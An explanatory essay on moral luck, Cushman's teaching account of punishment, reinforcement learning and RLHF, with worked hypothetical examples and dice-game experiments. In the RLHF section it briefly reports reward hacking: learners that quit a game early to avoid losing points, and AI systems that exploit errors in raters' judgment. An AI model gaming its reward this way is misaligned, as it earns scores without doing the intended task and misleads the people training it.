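# Punishment and blame as teaching signals, from moral luck to human feedback for AI

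## Moral luck, learning from reward, and human feedback

People often blame and punish one person more than another because of how things turned out, even though both acted alike and neither controlled the difference. Philosophers call this moral luck. *Crime and punishment* (Cushman, 2008) gives the example of Hal and Peter, who both drive drunk from a bar and lose control on snowy roads. Hal hits a neighbour's tree, while Peter hits and kills a young girl. By Cushman's figures for Massachusetts, Hal could expect a $250 fine, and Peter between two and a half and fifteen years in prison.

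This gap in punishment is hard to accept but also hard to fix, because a $250 fine for killing a child seems far too little, and years in prison for hitting a tree seem far too much. The gap may be a mistake, or it may serve a purpose. Cushman and several colleagues have since developed the teaching account, according to which human punishment has its features because they changed learners' behaviour, and depends on results because learners can learn from them. The question now matters in practice too, because engineers train AI systems on the approval and disapproval of human raters, who may also judge by results.

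### The puzzle

The case for treating Hal and Peter alike rests on the control principle. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Luck* (2004) defines this as the principle that we can judge people morally only to the extent that what we judge them for depends on factors under their control. It follows that we ought not to judge two people differently if the only other differences between them are outside their control. Ordinary excuses support the principle. For example, you stop blaming a woman for stepping on your toes when you learn that somebody pushed her.

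Thomas Nagel's *Moral Luck* (1979) contrasts this principle with the judgments people actually make. A truck driver who runs over a child through no fault of his own will feel terrible, but he has nothing to reproach himself with. If he had neglected to have his brakes checked, he would blame himself for the child's death, though he would blame himself only slightly for the same neglect if no child had run out. Similarly, the law punishes attempted murder less severely than murder, even if the victim survived only because a bird flew into the path of the bullet.

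Nagel thinks we cannot simply give up the control principle, because it is more than a generalisation from a few easy cases. Each time we notice a new way in which somebody lacked control, our blame weakens in that case too. Yet the judgments we have argued ourselves out of "reappear involuntarily as soon as the argument is over". Besides luck in results, Nagel counts luck in a person's circumstances, in their character and in the causes of their choices. Applying the principle to all of these leaves almost nothing to judge. Hal and Peter differ only in their luck in results, which is the kind that matters for punishment as a lesson.

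Nagel also suggests a rough rule for negligence and failed attempts, that blame corresponds to the product of the fault in the agent's mind and the seriousness of the outcome. If the fault is zero, so is the blame, however terrible the result. This fits a pair of cases in MIT OpenCourseWare's *Session 15* (2012), a handout for a course in the philosophy of law. A driver who is doing nothing wrong when he hits a child chasing a ball is unfortunate but no more to blame than before, while a drunk driver who hits a child on the sidewalk seems more to blame because he hit the child. The rule fails if taken literally, since a gunman whose bullet harmed no one would bear no blame. The people Cushman surveyed also came closer to adding the two quantities than to multiplying them.

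Nagel's essay began as a reply to Bernard Williams's *Moral Luck* (1976), which considers the problem from the point of view of the person who acts. Williams's main example is a painter, loosely modelled on Gauguin, who turns away from people with pressing claims on him to live for his art. The painter cannot know beforehand whether he has the gift. Williams argues that only success could justify the choice, so any justification comes afterwards. Failure as a painter would show that he had been wrong, but if an injury on the way to Tahiti stopped him painting, nobody would ever know whether he had been.

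Williams also describes a driver who runs over a child through no fault of his own. The driver feels what Williams calls agent-regret, which no bystander feels, not even a passenger in the cab. Other people will rightly try to talk him out of it, but they would have doubts about a driver who let it go too easily.

Philosophers who want to keep the control principle have to explain why Peter seems worse than Hal. An argument reviewed in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy may partly explain this. We rarely know how firmly someone was committed to a plan, and a completed murder is some evidence that the killer was serious. If we could see that two would-be killers had exactly the same intentions and resolve, we would no longer want to treat them differently. The same review describes Michael Zimmerman's distinction between the scope of responsibility and its degree. On his view, Peter is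 responsible for more things than Hal, including a death, but not to a higher degree.

Henning Jensen grants that the two drivers are equally culpable but defends treating them unequally. He argues that everybody takes some risks, and that blaming everyone fully for every risk would set a standard of care that people could not live by. His defence concerns what punishing Peter achieves rather than what Peter deserves, and the teaching account starts from the same question.

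### Taking an act apart

Psychologists study these judgments with short stories in which they change one fact at a time. In one such story, from *Preserved intention understanding during moral judgments in schizophrenia*, Grace and a friend are visiting a chemical plant, and Grace puts a white powder in the friend's coffee. She believes the powder is either sugar or poison, and the friend either dies or survives. This gives four cases: a harmless act, an accidental death, a failed murder attempt and a murder.

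The action, putting powder into a cup, is the same in all four cases. The outcome is whether the friend lives or dies. Grace's belief is what she takes the powder to be, and her intention is what she means to bring about. On a standard philosophical definition, she intends the death only if she both wants and foresees it.

Cushman uses the example of a cake to distinguish wanting harm from foreseeing it. If I feed a guest a cake I believe is poisonous, I do wrong even if I wish the guest no harm. If I hope the cake is poisonous, without the slightest belief that it is, on Cushman's view I do nothing wrong by serving it.

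Grace would be negligent if her jar had a warning label and she didn't read it. She would still believe that she was adding sugar, and she would still wish her friend well, but she would have missed a risk that she should have noticed. According to *Mental states*, a review of research on moral judgment (Kupfer, Fessler and colleagues, 2026), people who judge negligence consider how probable the harm was and whether the agent took proper care. Drunk drivers like Hal and Peter are also negligent, because they should have known that they might crash, even though they presumably did not think that they would that evening.

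Punishment is outcome-based when it depends on the harm that actually happened, and policy-based when it depends on the risk, intention or rule behind the act, regardless of the outcome. Hal's $250 penalty is policy-based, because he would owe it for drunk driving even if he had missed the tree. Peter's years in prison are largely outcome-based. Most people seem to want some of each. Kupfer and colleagues report that people judge wrongness mainly by mental states but give outcomes much more weight when they assign blame and punishment.

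### Learning from reward

Whether a punishment teaches anything depends on how its target learns. Reinforcement learning, a branch of computer science, studies learners that repeat actions followed by reward and drop actions followed by punishment.

A delivery driver can take a steep road over a hill or a longer road around it. The *state* is the situation in which she chooses, here a frosty morning or a dry one. The *action* is the road she takes. The *reward* is a number for how well things went: say 10 for the time that the hill road saves, 0 for the long road and −1,000 for a crash. Her *policy* is her rule for choosing an action in each state, for instance "hill road when dry, long road in frost". The *value* of an action is the total reward that she can expect from it on average, later rewards included. If one frosty trip in fifty over the hill ends in a crash, the value of the hill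 road in frost is

0.98 × 10 − 0.02 × 1,000 = −10.2

and she does better to go around. But nobody has told her the odds, and experience may mislead her for a long time. The chance of driving over the hill on twenty frosty mornings without a crash is 0.98 to the power of 20, or about two in three. Most drivers with this bad policy would finish such a winter having collected nothing but rewards for it.

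A *model-free* learner stores only how well each action has paid in each state. After every trip it moves the stored value part of the way towards the reward that it has just received:

new value = old value + α × (reward − old value)

Here α, the learning rate, is a number between 0 and 1. With α at 0.1 and a starting value of zero, twenty quiet mornings raise the stored value of the hill road to about 8.8. One crash then lowers it to about −92. The learner doesn't need to know about ice or brakes to make these updates.

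A *model-based* learner predicts consequences from knowledge of how the world works, such as that frost makes the bend slippery and that a loaded van takes longer to stop. It can reject the hill road without having crashed there. It can also start using the road again on the day the council spreads grit, whereas the model-free learner would have to make new trips to find out that anything had changed.

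A crash also doesn't show which choice was at fault. Suppose the driver had skipped a brake check in the autumn, slept badly, chosen the hill and braked late at the bend. The −1,000 arrives as a single penalty at the end, with nothing to show how much each of the four contributed. Working out which earlier choice deserves the credit or the blame is called *credit assignment*. Williams in effect does some of it for his painter when he sets aside the injury on the way to Tahiti, since a chance injury is little evidence of whether the decision was good.

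Rewards and punishments can come from other people as well as from things like icy roads. Partner control means changing a partner's behaviour by reward or punishment. Partner choice means staying with a good partner and leaving a bad one, which can benefit the person choosing even if the bad partner learns nothing.

### Training AI on human judgments

In ordinary reinforcement learning, a designer has to write the reward in advance. This is difficult for a task such as answering questions well, and a faulty reward can lead to reward hacking, in which the learner earns a high score in a way its designers did not want. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) mentions learners that left a game early to avoid losing points. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) replaces the hand-written reward with human judgments.

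In its common form RLHF begins with raters, who compare two outputs, for instance two answers to the same question, and mark the one they prefer. Engineers then fit a reward model to these choices. The reward model is a separate program that takes in an output and returns a number, and the fitting adjusts it until the outputs that raters preferred tend to get the higher numbers. A widely used formula links the scores to the choices:

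probability that a rater prefers A to B = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

Equal scores mean an even chance, and a one-point lead means a chance of about 73 per cent. The last step is to train the AI system itself (the policy, in the terms used for the delivery driver) by reinforcement learning on the reward model's scores. Because the reward model replaces the raters here, the system can train on many more outputs than people could read.

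This last step is normally model-free, regardless of what the AI system knows about the world. Training makes high-scoring outputs more likely and low-scoring ones less likely, and the score comes without an explanation. In some variants, raters give marks, corrections or comments in plain language instead of comparisons. Some newer methods skip the reward model and train the policy directly on human feedback. Kaufmann and colleagues acknowledge debate over how well RLHF solves the problem of faulty rewards, because a system may learn to exploit errors in the raters' judgment.

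### What a rater might penalise

A rater who gives a low score may be objecting to any of four things. Suppose a user asks an AI assistant for a short program to clear old files off a company's server.

- The output is the script itself, as it stands on the screen.
- The later effect in the world comes when somebody runs the script. It may free some space or it may wipe out a customer's records, depending partly on what happened to be in the folder.
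- The steps are what the assistant did on the way to the script, such as checking, or failing to check, which folders were in use.
- The policy is the general rule of which this script is one instance, perhaps that of writing commands to delete files without first asking for confirmation.

In the case of Hal and Peter, the output would be the drunken drive, and the effect would be hitting the tree or the girl. The steps would include drinking the beers and deciding to pick up the keys, and the policy would be to drive home after drinking.

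AI researchers call a score for the final result alone *outcome feedback*, and a score for the steps or the method *process feedback*. The word "outcome" can mislead here, because the final result that a rater scores is often just the output, while the bad luck that sent Peter to prison lay in the effect of what he did.

Ordinary RLHF raters see mainly the output. They compare two texts, usually before anybody has acted on either, so they have no real-world consequences to react to. They may see few or none of the steps that produced the texts, and a single pair of answers is weak evidence about how a policy behaves over many requests. Chance still affects what they rate, because language models normally pick their words partly at random, and the same policy may produce a safe script one day and a dangerous one the next. Much of that chance averages out over many thousands of comparisons,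 but the average doesn't include harm that occurs only after the rating.

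## Theory and models: why a teacher might punish outcomes

A teacher who wanted to stop people driving drunk could fine every drunk driver the same amount or punish only those who hit somebody. The second method seems worse, because most drunk drivers get home safely and would learn nothing. The teaching account has to explain why human punishment still depends so much on whether the driver crashes.

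### From learning to punishment

Punishing somebody takes effort and risks retaliation, so natural selection should favour it only if it benefits the punisher. Martin and Cushman (2015), in *To Punish or to Leave*, take the benefit to be a change in the other person's behaviour that helps the punisher in later dealings. A punishment that teaches its target nothing brings no such benefit, so the way people punish should fit the way they learn. Cushman had already built a research project on this inference. His 2012 proposal to the US National Science Foundation set out to "explain the way we punish by investigating the way we learn" (reproduced in the grants database Grantome).

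The project's final report gives the example of a child who breaks a plate while setting the table. The child meant no harm, but a mild scolding might still teach them to be more careful. Martin and Cushman call an accident a "teachable moment". They add that people may harm you without realising it. A neighbour who practises the piano every evening, for example, may not know that the sound wakes your baby. The neighbour has no bad intention to punish, but if you complain about the effect, they learn what to change.

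These examples show why a teacher should not look at intentions alone, but not why a teacher should respond to luck. Chance has little to do with the piano, which wakes the baby every evening, and a parent could scold the child for carrying too many plates before any of them fell. A policy-based teacher who punished risk would punish both the neighbour and the child. Cushman proposed testing, with games of dice and darts, whether people learn better from punishment based on outcomes or on intent. But punishing outcomes would also have to teach better than punishing risk to explain the difference between Hal and Peter, and that is much harder to show.

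The account also assumes that punishment changes behaviour, but *Punishment*, a review, concludes that it does so only in some contexts. In laboratory games, people who fail to cooperate sometimes respond to light punishment but not to harsh punishment, or respond in early rounds but not in later ones. The review cites a meta-analysis of 18 societies, which found that the possibility of punishment raised cooperation more in wealthy, high-trust societies than in poorer, low-trust ones. The meta-analysis also found signs that journals favoured studies with positive results. Most experiments that link punishment to more cooperation prevent its targets from retaliating. The account could still be right, because even a modest average effect might have left punishers better off over many generations.

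### What the account predicts

If punishment is for teaching, outcomes should matter more when people punish than when they choose partners. Someone choosing a partner needs to predict how that person will behave, and what people do intentionally predicts this better than what they do by accident. Martin and Cushman found roughly this pattern in a dice game played for money. Punishment depended on both the other player's choice and the roll, while the decision to change partners depended almost entirely on the choice.

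Martin and Cushman use the pattern against two older explanations, both of which treat moral luck as a mistake. The first is that bad outcomes upset people, and the distress makes their judgments harsher. The second is that people who hear of a bad outcome revise their view of the agent's state of mind, deciding for instance that a driver who crashed must have been reckless. Martin and Cushman argue that either mistake should affect people's choice of partners as much as it affects punishment. The argument is reasonable but not conclusive, since distress might make people more inclined to punish than to change partners. Martin and Cushman also say that their study is not decisive.

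In an earlier talk, *Two Functions of Morality*, Cushman (2013) drew a different contrast, between deciding which behaviours to punish in others and deciding which to perform oneself. He argued that these separate tasks lead us to punish accidents without regarding them as wrong. A standard for choosing one's own acts has to concern what one can intend, because nobody can choose to avoid bad luck.

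A second prediction is that people should excuse harm that the agent could not control, because punishment can't change behaviour the agent doesn't control. The final report on Cushman's project compares someone who drops a plate during a seizure with someone who slips and might have been more careful. Its surveys supported the prediction. Justin Martin's dissertation, *The Adaptive Logic of Moral Luck* (2018), also reports that people punished accidental harm less when the agent had no control over the behaviour. But anyone who accepts the control principle or is familiar with ordinary excuses would expect this too. The final report adds that lack of control made no such difference to judgments of character, which is more specific to the teaching account. Even this evidence is weaker than it looks, because people who already excuse an ordinary accident when judging character have little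 room to judge the person less harshly when they learn of the seizure.

The proposal also included a prediction that people may learn more easily from being punished for something they did than for something they failed to do, which would explain why the law is usually harder on harmful acts than on harmful omissions. The final report gives no result on this.

In the dissertation, Martin also asks who needs an extra incentive to punish. Victims gain directly from teaching the offender, so they should not need one. Onlookers gain less, so they should punish mainly when other people would punish them for standing by. Martin reports this pattern in both money games and written stories.

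A teacher interested in future behaviour would also have reason to punish carelessness that harmed nobody. Sarin and Cushman argue this in *Why do we punish negligent behaviors?*, proposing that people punish negligence to change how others think and behave later. The proposal fits the idea of punishment as teaching, but it makes moral luck more puzzling. If a drunk driver who hits nothing already deserves a lesson, the account needs a separate reason for punishing Peter so much more.

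### Evolved function and felt motive

Few people who punish think of themselves as teachers. Martin and Cushman cite research finding that people punish largely for retribution, to give wrongdoers what they deserve. They see no conflict between this and the teaching account, because the reason natural selection favoured an impulse can differ from a person's reason for acting on it.

*Are Humans Too Generous and Too Punitive?* similarly distinguishes between the "deep logic" of punishment, which is to change how others behave, and its "surface logic", which is the psychology shaped by our ancestors' circumstances. It compares punishment to sexual attraction. Men are still attracted to women who use birth control, but this doesn't show that attraction is unrelated to reproduction. Likewise, people who punish strangers in anonymous games they will play only once may be acting on an impulse that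 was useful in more usual conditions.

Martin and Cushman suggest that an impulse to punish might have served our ancestors better than calculation because it is quicker and harder to manipulate. Someone could escape a calculating punisher by stubbornly refusing to learn, since the punisher would see that more punishment was futile and give up. A punisher who simply wanted payback would carry on. But a blind impulse also leads to errors. In the dice game, a player who picks the fairer die and then rolls an unfair split has already made the best available choice, and punishing that player could even discourage fairness. Some participants still treated such players worse, which Martin and Cushman regard as the impulse misfiring.

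This reply could make the account impossible to test. If useful punishment counts as the function at work and useless punishment counts as a misfire, no pattern of punishment would be evidence against the account. It becomes testable only where it specifies what the impulse to punish responds to, such as whether the person had control. But then, since the punisher gains nothing by teaching either someone who had a seizure or a stranger they will never meet again, it is odd that people go easier on the first and still punish the second. Perhaps our ancestors often saw uncontrollable accidents and seldom met strangers only once, which is plausible but hard to check.

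*Punishment in Humans* (Cushman, 2015) describes criminal justice as a kind of exaptation, biologists' term for a trait that has acquired a use other than the one it evolved for. On this view, societies built their institutions on people's existing intuitions about who deserves punishment, so the sentences of modern courts do not come directly from evolution. Legislators and judges set Peter's sentence, and the teaching account would explain at most why it seems fitting to so many people.

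### Penalising harm or penalising risk

Mathematics can show what a teacher gains or loses by punishing outcomes, at least for a simple learner. Let the learner's policy be the probability with which it picks each available act. A *policy-gradient* method, the type of reinforcement learning that engineers commonly use in the last step of RLHF, adjusts these probabilities after every trial:

change in policy = −(learning rate) × penalty × direction of the act

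The direction of the act is the adjustment that would make the act just performed more likely. It is the gradient of log π(act), where π(act) is the probability of the act under the current policy. Because of the minus sign, a penalty makes the act less likely, and a larger penalty reduces its probability more.

Suppose that each act causes harm with some probability p. An outcome-based teacher charges a penalty C when harm happens and nothing when it doesn't. A risk-based teacher charges C × p every time. For any given act, the outcome-based penalty is C on a fraction p of the trials and zero on the rest, so its average is also C × p. The direction depends only on the act and is the same whether or not harm follows. The average update after that act is therefore

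−(learning rate) × C × p × direction of the act

under either teacher. Since this is true of every act, it is true of any mixture of acts, and on average both teachers move the learner the same way at the same speed. This gives the teaching account a sound starting point. A punisher who knows nothing about intentions or probabilities, and simply reacts to harm, will still push such a learner towards safer acts.

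But the updates vary more under the outcome-based teacher. Leaving out the learning rate,

variance when punishing harm = variance when punishing risk + average of [C² × p × (1 − p) × direction²]

The added term comes from luck in individual trials, and it disappears only if every act is either certain to do harm or certain not to. A teacher who knows the risks therefore gives a more consistent signal by punishing each act according to its risk of harm.

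The same algebra applies to the seizure. If every act available to the learner has the same p, the pushes away from the different acts cancel out on average. Punishment then only adds noise, so a good teacher would excuse harm that such a learner cannot control.

### How many accidents a lesson takes

An example shows how large the difference can be. Its numbers are hypothetical, and the arithmetic comes from no published study.

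Say that careful acts cause harm 1 per cent of the time and careless acts 5 per cent, and that the penalty for harm is 100. The average penalty is then 1 for a careful act and 5 for a careless one, a difference of 4. The variance of the penalty is 100² × p × (1 − p), which comes to 99 for careful acts and 475 for careless ones. A learner who tries each act n times and compares the two averages faces a standard error (the typical size of the error due to chance) of

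√((99 + 475) / n)

A common rule of thumb is to trust a difference once it is twice its standard error. Here that requires n = 4 × 574 / 4² = 143.5, or about 144 trials of each act. Over those trials, the learner causes between eight and nine harms on average.

A teacher who punished each act according to its true risk, 1 for a careful act and 5 for a careless one, would need only one trial of each and no accidents. The policy-gradient learner's updates also vary much less when the teacher punishes risk instead of harm. If the learner picks the two acts equally often and stores its policy as the log-odds of carelessness, the average update has size 1 under both teachers (again leaving out the learning rate), but the update's variance is 2.25 when the teacher punishes risk and 74 when the teacher punishes harm.

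In practice punishers don't see everything, and they may take a careful act for a careless one. Suppose that the risk-based teacher misreads the act at random with probability e. The average penalties become 1 + 4e for careful acts and 5 − 4e for careless ones, so the difference shrinks to 4(1 − 2e), while each penalty now has a variance of 16e(1 − e). The number of trials of each act needed for a gap of two standard errors is

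n = 8e(1 − e) / (1 − 2e)²

with a minimum of one.

| What the teacher punishes | Chance of misreading the act | Trials of each act |
|---|---|---|
| Risk | 0 | 1 |
| Risk | 0.1 | 2 |
| Risk | 0.2 | 4 |
| Risk | 0.3 | 11 |
| Risk | 0.4 | 48 |
| Risk | 0.44 | 137 |
| Harm | does not apply | 144 |

A teacher who misjudges the act three times in ten still teaches about thirteen times as fast as one who punishes only when harm occurs. The two methods are equally fast only when e is about 0.44, close to the 0.5 of a teacher who guesses by coin toss. Random error about what people did will therefore rarely justify punishing outcomes.

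Misreading also weakens the incentive. At e = 0.3 the average difference between the penalties is only 1.6, so a learner who saves effort worth 2 by being careless would stay careless even if it fully understood the penalties. A teacher could restore the average penalties of 5 and 1 by penalizing acts that look careless by 8 and rewarding acts that look careful by 2, but the number of trials would stay at 11.

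Punishing outcomes works better where harm is common. If one act led to harm a third of the time and the other two thirds of the time, 16 trials of each would be enough. Punishing outcomes works worst for rare disasters such as fatal crashes, which are rare even among drunk drivers. Hardly anyone could learn from their own fatal crashes in the way the example requires. If sentences like Peter's teach people not to drive drunk, the people who learn must mainly be other drivers who hear about them.

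### Faked care and unknown causes

A teacher who punishes risk has a worse problem than random error if learners can choose what the teacher sees. A driver might fill in the brake-check form without checking the brakes. If the forgery always succeeds, the teacher gives a penalty of 1 for both real and faked checks, so no number of trials will teach drivers to prefer real ones. If faking is easier, the penalties teach drivers to fake. Punishing harm teaches more slowly and noisily, but it keeps the full difference of 4 between checking and faking, because a faked check doesn't make the van's brakes work.

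*Why human societies adopt rigid moral rules* models the related problem of whether to trust people who failed to contribute to a joint effort but seem to have had an excuse. Others go on trusting them under a flexible norm but not under a rigid one. Which norm can last depends on how much people discount the future, since impatient people are less likely to repay trust, and on plausible deniability, or how easily someone can pass off selfishness as hardship. When people are patient and deceptive excuses are difficult, only the flexible norm is stable. As impatience and deniability rise, the flexible norm collapses and cooperation survives only under the rigid one. If impatience becomes extreme, cooperation breaks down altogether.

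This supports the idea that strict judgment makes more sense when excuses are easy to fake. However, the people in this model are deciding whom to trust, and according to the teaching account, excuses should count in that decision. If ignoring excuses is worthwhile because they can be faked, people should be stricter when choosing partners as well as when punishing.

A teacher who doesn't know the risks also has reason to punish outcomes. Suppose the delivery driver's employer thinks the hill road causes crashes, when the real cause is worn brakes. Fines for using the hill road would teach her to take the long road with worn brakes. Fining drivers for crashes would avoid this mistake, because over many trips more of the fines would fall on those who skipped the brake check, even if nobody worked out why. Martin and Cushman's case of a partner who unknowingly does harm is similar, except that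 the punisher knows what is wrong and only the learner doesn't.

When the teacher knows which feature of an act is dangerous and only the learner doesn't, the teacher can do better than wait for harm. The employer could fine the driver on the morning she skipped the brake check, before she set off, and the reason for the fine would be fairly clear. An accident may still help by drawing attention to the right feature of the act, as the broken plate does for the child, but the child sees the broken plate with or without a scolding. So the case for punishing outcomes is strongest where people can fake care, or where the punishers don't know which feature of the act is dangerous. Neither condition holds for Hal and Peter, since everyone knows that drunk driving is dangerous and a breath test is hard to fake.

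### Employers and courts

Economists have studied a similar problem between employers and workers. An employer who can't see how hard somebody works may pay according to results, which depend partly on luck. This is a drawback because workers generally dislike risk to their income. In 1979 Bengt Holmström stated what economists now call the informativeness principle, that a contract should include a further measure if it adds information about what the worker did beyond what the other measures give. Otherwise the measure only adds risk.

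The principle gives outcomes a limited role in punishment. If a punisher already knows exactly what somebody did, the harm adds no information about the act, and the penalty should not depend on it. If the punisher is unsure, harm is evidence about the act. With the risks in the earlier example and even odds beforehand, one accident raises the probability that the act was careless from 50 to about 83 per cent, while the absence of an accident lowers it only to about 49 per cent.

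A teacher who misreads acts three times in ten can therefore do a little better by penalizing harm as well as apparent carelessness. The best combination reduces the number of trials from 11 to 10, and its penalty for causing harm is about three quarters as large as the extra penalty for looking careless. (These figures are again hypothetical.) The resulting difference in punishment is far smaller than the one between Peter's years in prison and Hal's $250. The principle also gives no reason to punish two drivers differently when we know they behaved identically, as we do in the puzzle of moral luck.

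Courts that award damages face a comparable choice. They can make people pay for the harm they cause however careful they were, which is called *strict liability*, or only if they took less care than the law requires, which is called *negligence*. Kupfer and colleagues include this kind of legal difference among the factors that change how much mental states count, since strict liability doesn't require the guilty mind that criminal law usually does.

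In the standard economic analysis, strict liability and negligence rules can produce the same amount of care. Suppose that being careful costs a driver 3 per trip and that the risks and the harm are as before. Under strict liability, a careful trip costs the driver 3 + 1 = 4 on average and a careless one costs 5. Under a negligence rule, the careful trip costs 3 and the careless one still costs 5. The driver takes care under both rules. But a driver who values a trip at 3.5 will make it under the negligence rule and stay at home under strict liability, which is better overall because the trip costs the driver and possible victims 4 in total. Strict liability also spares the court from finding out how careful the driver was, which is why outcome-based punishment has an advantage when learners can fake care.

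Strict liability works less well when the harm exceeds what the driver can pay. If the driver has only 50 to lose, being careless costs 2.5 on average under strict liability and being careful costs 3.5, so the driver takes the risk. A fine of 5 for every careless trip, whether or not it caused harm, would still work. The fine would also be policy-based in a way the negligence rule is not, because under that rule a negligent driver who hits nobody pays no damages.

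These calculations assume that drivers already know the odds and the law, so they can work out the expected penalty for carelessness before setting off, without learning from experience. The teaching account is about people who have to learn this, and the noise in outcome-based punishment matters much more for them.

### Stubborn victims and flexible thieves

Simulations in which both sides can learn support Martin and Cushman's claim that a blind impulse resists manipulation. *Evolution of Flexibility and Rigidity in Retaliatory Punishment* (Morris, MacGlashan and colleagues, 2017) studies a game between a thief and a victim. The thief can steal something worth s, and the victim can then give up an amount c to impose a loss p on the thief. The pair meet repeatedly, so each can adapt to the other or refuse to.

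Suppose s is 2, c is 1 and p is 3. If the victim always punishes, the thief loses 1 on every theft and would do better to stop. If the thief never stops, the victim loses 3 by punishing but only 2 by doing nothing, and would do better to stop punishing. Each player therefore wants to be stubborn and have the other give way. If both are stubborn, the thief loses 1 and the victim loses 3 in every round.

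Punishing a theft always leaves the victim worse off in that round, whatever the thief is like. Any benefit comes later, in thefts that don't occur. A victim who learns mainly from immediate rewards will therefore learn not to punish. For the thief, the immediate result of stealing depends on whom he steals from, so he learns accurately which victims to leave alone. If both players learn this way, they are likely to end up with regular theft and no punishment.

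Morris and colleagues combined an evolutionary analysis with simulations of reinforcement learners and an experiment on people. They found that flexibility lets a player treat different opponents differently, but in a competitive game it can also lead a learner into bad habits. How learning unfolds in the game determines which effect matters more for each player. Punishment evolves to be rigid, and the response to it evolves to be flexible.

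In an earlier version of the work, *Flexible theft and resolute punishment* (MacGlashan, Littman and Cushman, 2014) simulated agents that used Q-learning, a common model-free method. The agents reproduced in proportion to their real payoffs, but they learned from a subjective reward that itself evolved and could differ from those payoffs. For instance, they could evolve an inner bonus for punishing a thief, even though punishing used up resources. The agents typically evolved a bias towards punishing thieves that was too strong for experience to remove. They also evolved a bias against stealing, but it was weak enough that they quickly learned to steal from victims who didn't punish. People who played the game showed a similar pattern of flexible theft and persistent punishment.

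The inner bonus is a good model of a retributive motive. It makes punishing worthwhile in itself, and so changes the behaviour of thieves who can learn. This is the strongest formal support for separating the function of punishment from its motive. But it does not extend to moral luck, because theft in this game is a choice, not an accident. A victim who stubbornly punished every careless act, harmful or not, would be just as hard to discourage from punishing as one who stubbornly punished every harm.

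Persistent punishment could also have evolved because of its effect on people other than the offender. In the model in *Evolution of deterrence with costly reputation information*, people can give up some of their payoff to learn how somebody has recently responded to provocation. Someone who always retaliates gets a reputation that deters others, so they can benefit from retaliating even if the offender never learns anything.

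### Choosing partners before teaching them

The teaching account holds that punishment evolved mainly as a means of partner control. The philosopher True Gibson disagrees with this emphasis for judgments of responsibility more generally. He argues in *Intention-Sensitivity in the Evolution of Moral Responsibility Judgment* that these judgments served mainly to sort good partners from bad ones, and that they were sensitive to intentions from the beginning.

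Gibson argues against two earlier accounts that focus on punishment. Matteo Mameli proposed that hunting large game made it useful to feel anger at people who broke norms, and "meta-anger" at anyone who didn't share that anger. Gibson objects that meta-anger protects punishers only once it is common, so it is hard to see how it could have spread from a few individuals. He also cites Marcelo Fischborn, who criticizes the proposal using evidence collected by Christopher Boehm that most societies resembling those of our distant ancestors show nothing like meta-anger. That evidence also fits poorly with Martin's dissertation, which reports that people punish onlookers who fail to punish.

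Fischborn's own account starts about 400,000 years ago with pairs of people who hunted and gathered together. Gibson illustrates it with two imaginary partners collecting honey. Ha climbs a tree and cuts down a beehive, but Lok, who is supposed to catch it in an animal hide, gets scared and lets it smash. On Fischborn's account, Ha only needs to notice the failure and want to punish it, because a rebuke will make Lok more reliable next time. Ha's anger doesn't have to depend on whether Lok meant to let the hive fall. The teaching account treats accidents in a similar way.

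Gibson replies that a capacity probably played a part in early moral judgment if our ancestors already had it and would have gained by using it. For the first condition, he relies on experiments with chimpanzees. In one, chimpanzees had learned that a mark on a box meant food. When an experimenter marked one box deliberately and another by accident, they preferred the deliberately marked box. In another, they were much less upset by an experimenter who dropped a grape while offering it than by one who pulled it away. Gibson acknowledges that this comparison is flawed, because dropping a grape and pulling it away are different movements. Still, if chimpanzees can tell deliberate acts from accidental ones, the ancestor we shared with them some six million years ago probably could too, long before anyone made moral judgments.

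For the second condition, he describes two mistakes that someone blind to intentions would make. If Lok's spear accidentally wounds a third hunter, Ha might avoid a good partner from then on. If the third hunter brings home a carcass, tries to keep it all and shares it only because he can't defend it, Ha might think he is generous. Either mistake could be harmful in a species that depended on dangerous joint work. Partner choice also avoids part of the problem of who takes on the burden of punishing. Gibson suggests that punishing a food thief benefits the punisher mainly by showing others that he is a good partner, and only secondarily by changing the thief.

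Nicolas Baumard goes further. *Ostracism and fines in a public goods game with accidental contributions* reports his argument that partner choice alone can explain human cooperation. He cites anthropological evidence that costly punishment is extremely rare in hunter-gatherer societies, and points out that leaving a bad partner requires little sacrifice by comparison. If he is right, the teaching account explains a practice our ancestors seldom engaged in. A defender of the account could reply that scolding is also punishment and requires very little of the punisher.

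Gibson's argument weakens the teaching account less than it may seem to, because Cushman and Martin also expect people to choose partners by their intentions. They disagree about how important partner choice was compared with teaching, and Gibson's method can't settle this. He acknowledges that showing a capacity was available and useful may only weakly support the claim that our ancestors used it. He also cites J. Kiley Hamlin's experiments, in which babies in their first year preferred a puppet that had harmed another by accident to one that had tried and failed to do harm. But choosing a puppet is a form of partner choice, so the result doesn't show how the babies would punish. Gibson also doesn't explain why accidents should increase punishment at all, which the teaching account was built to explain.

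Neither view easily explains moral judgment in some small-scale societies. Gibson reports that intentions make little difference to adults' moral judgments among the Yasawan people of Fiji, the Hadza of Tanzania and the Himba of Namibia and Angola. He suggests that children everywhere begin by judging intentions and that some cultures later teach them to judge outcomes, and he proposes testing this with infants in these societies. He also says that people in such societies judge the character of an accidental killer much as they judge a murderer's, and punish the two much alike. This is a further problem for the teaching account, which predicts that judgments of character should ignore accidents even where punishment does not.

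## Money games: punishing a partner for a roll of the dice

Economists often study punishment with games in which one player divides money and another responds. The first player normally chooses the split, so a second player who punishes a stingy share could be reacting to the choice or to the lost money. In a "trembling hand" game, the first player (the roller) only picks a die, and the roll decides the split. The second player (the responder) sees both the choice of die and the result. The name comes from an imagined gunman whose shaking hand makes him miss a man he meant to kill, or kill a man he meant only to frighten.

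### Three dice and ten dollars

In *Accidental Outcomes Guide Punishment in a "Trembling Hand" Game*, Cushman, Dreber and colleagues (2009) gave the roller $10 and a choice of three dice for splitting it with the responder. Each die had a two-thirds chance of producing one split and a one-sixth chance of each of the other two. The selfish die usually left the roller with all $10, the fair die usually gave each player $5, and the generous die usually gave everything to the responder.

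The responder could then add up to $9 to the roller's winnings or take up to $9 away, at no cost to the responder. The experimenters applied the responder's decision in only one game in ten, so rollers had little reason to choose a die out of fear of losing money. Before learning what the roller had done, responders wrote down how much they would add or take away for each of the nine combinations of die and split. The instructions mentioned "additions and subtractions" but never punishment.

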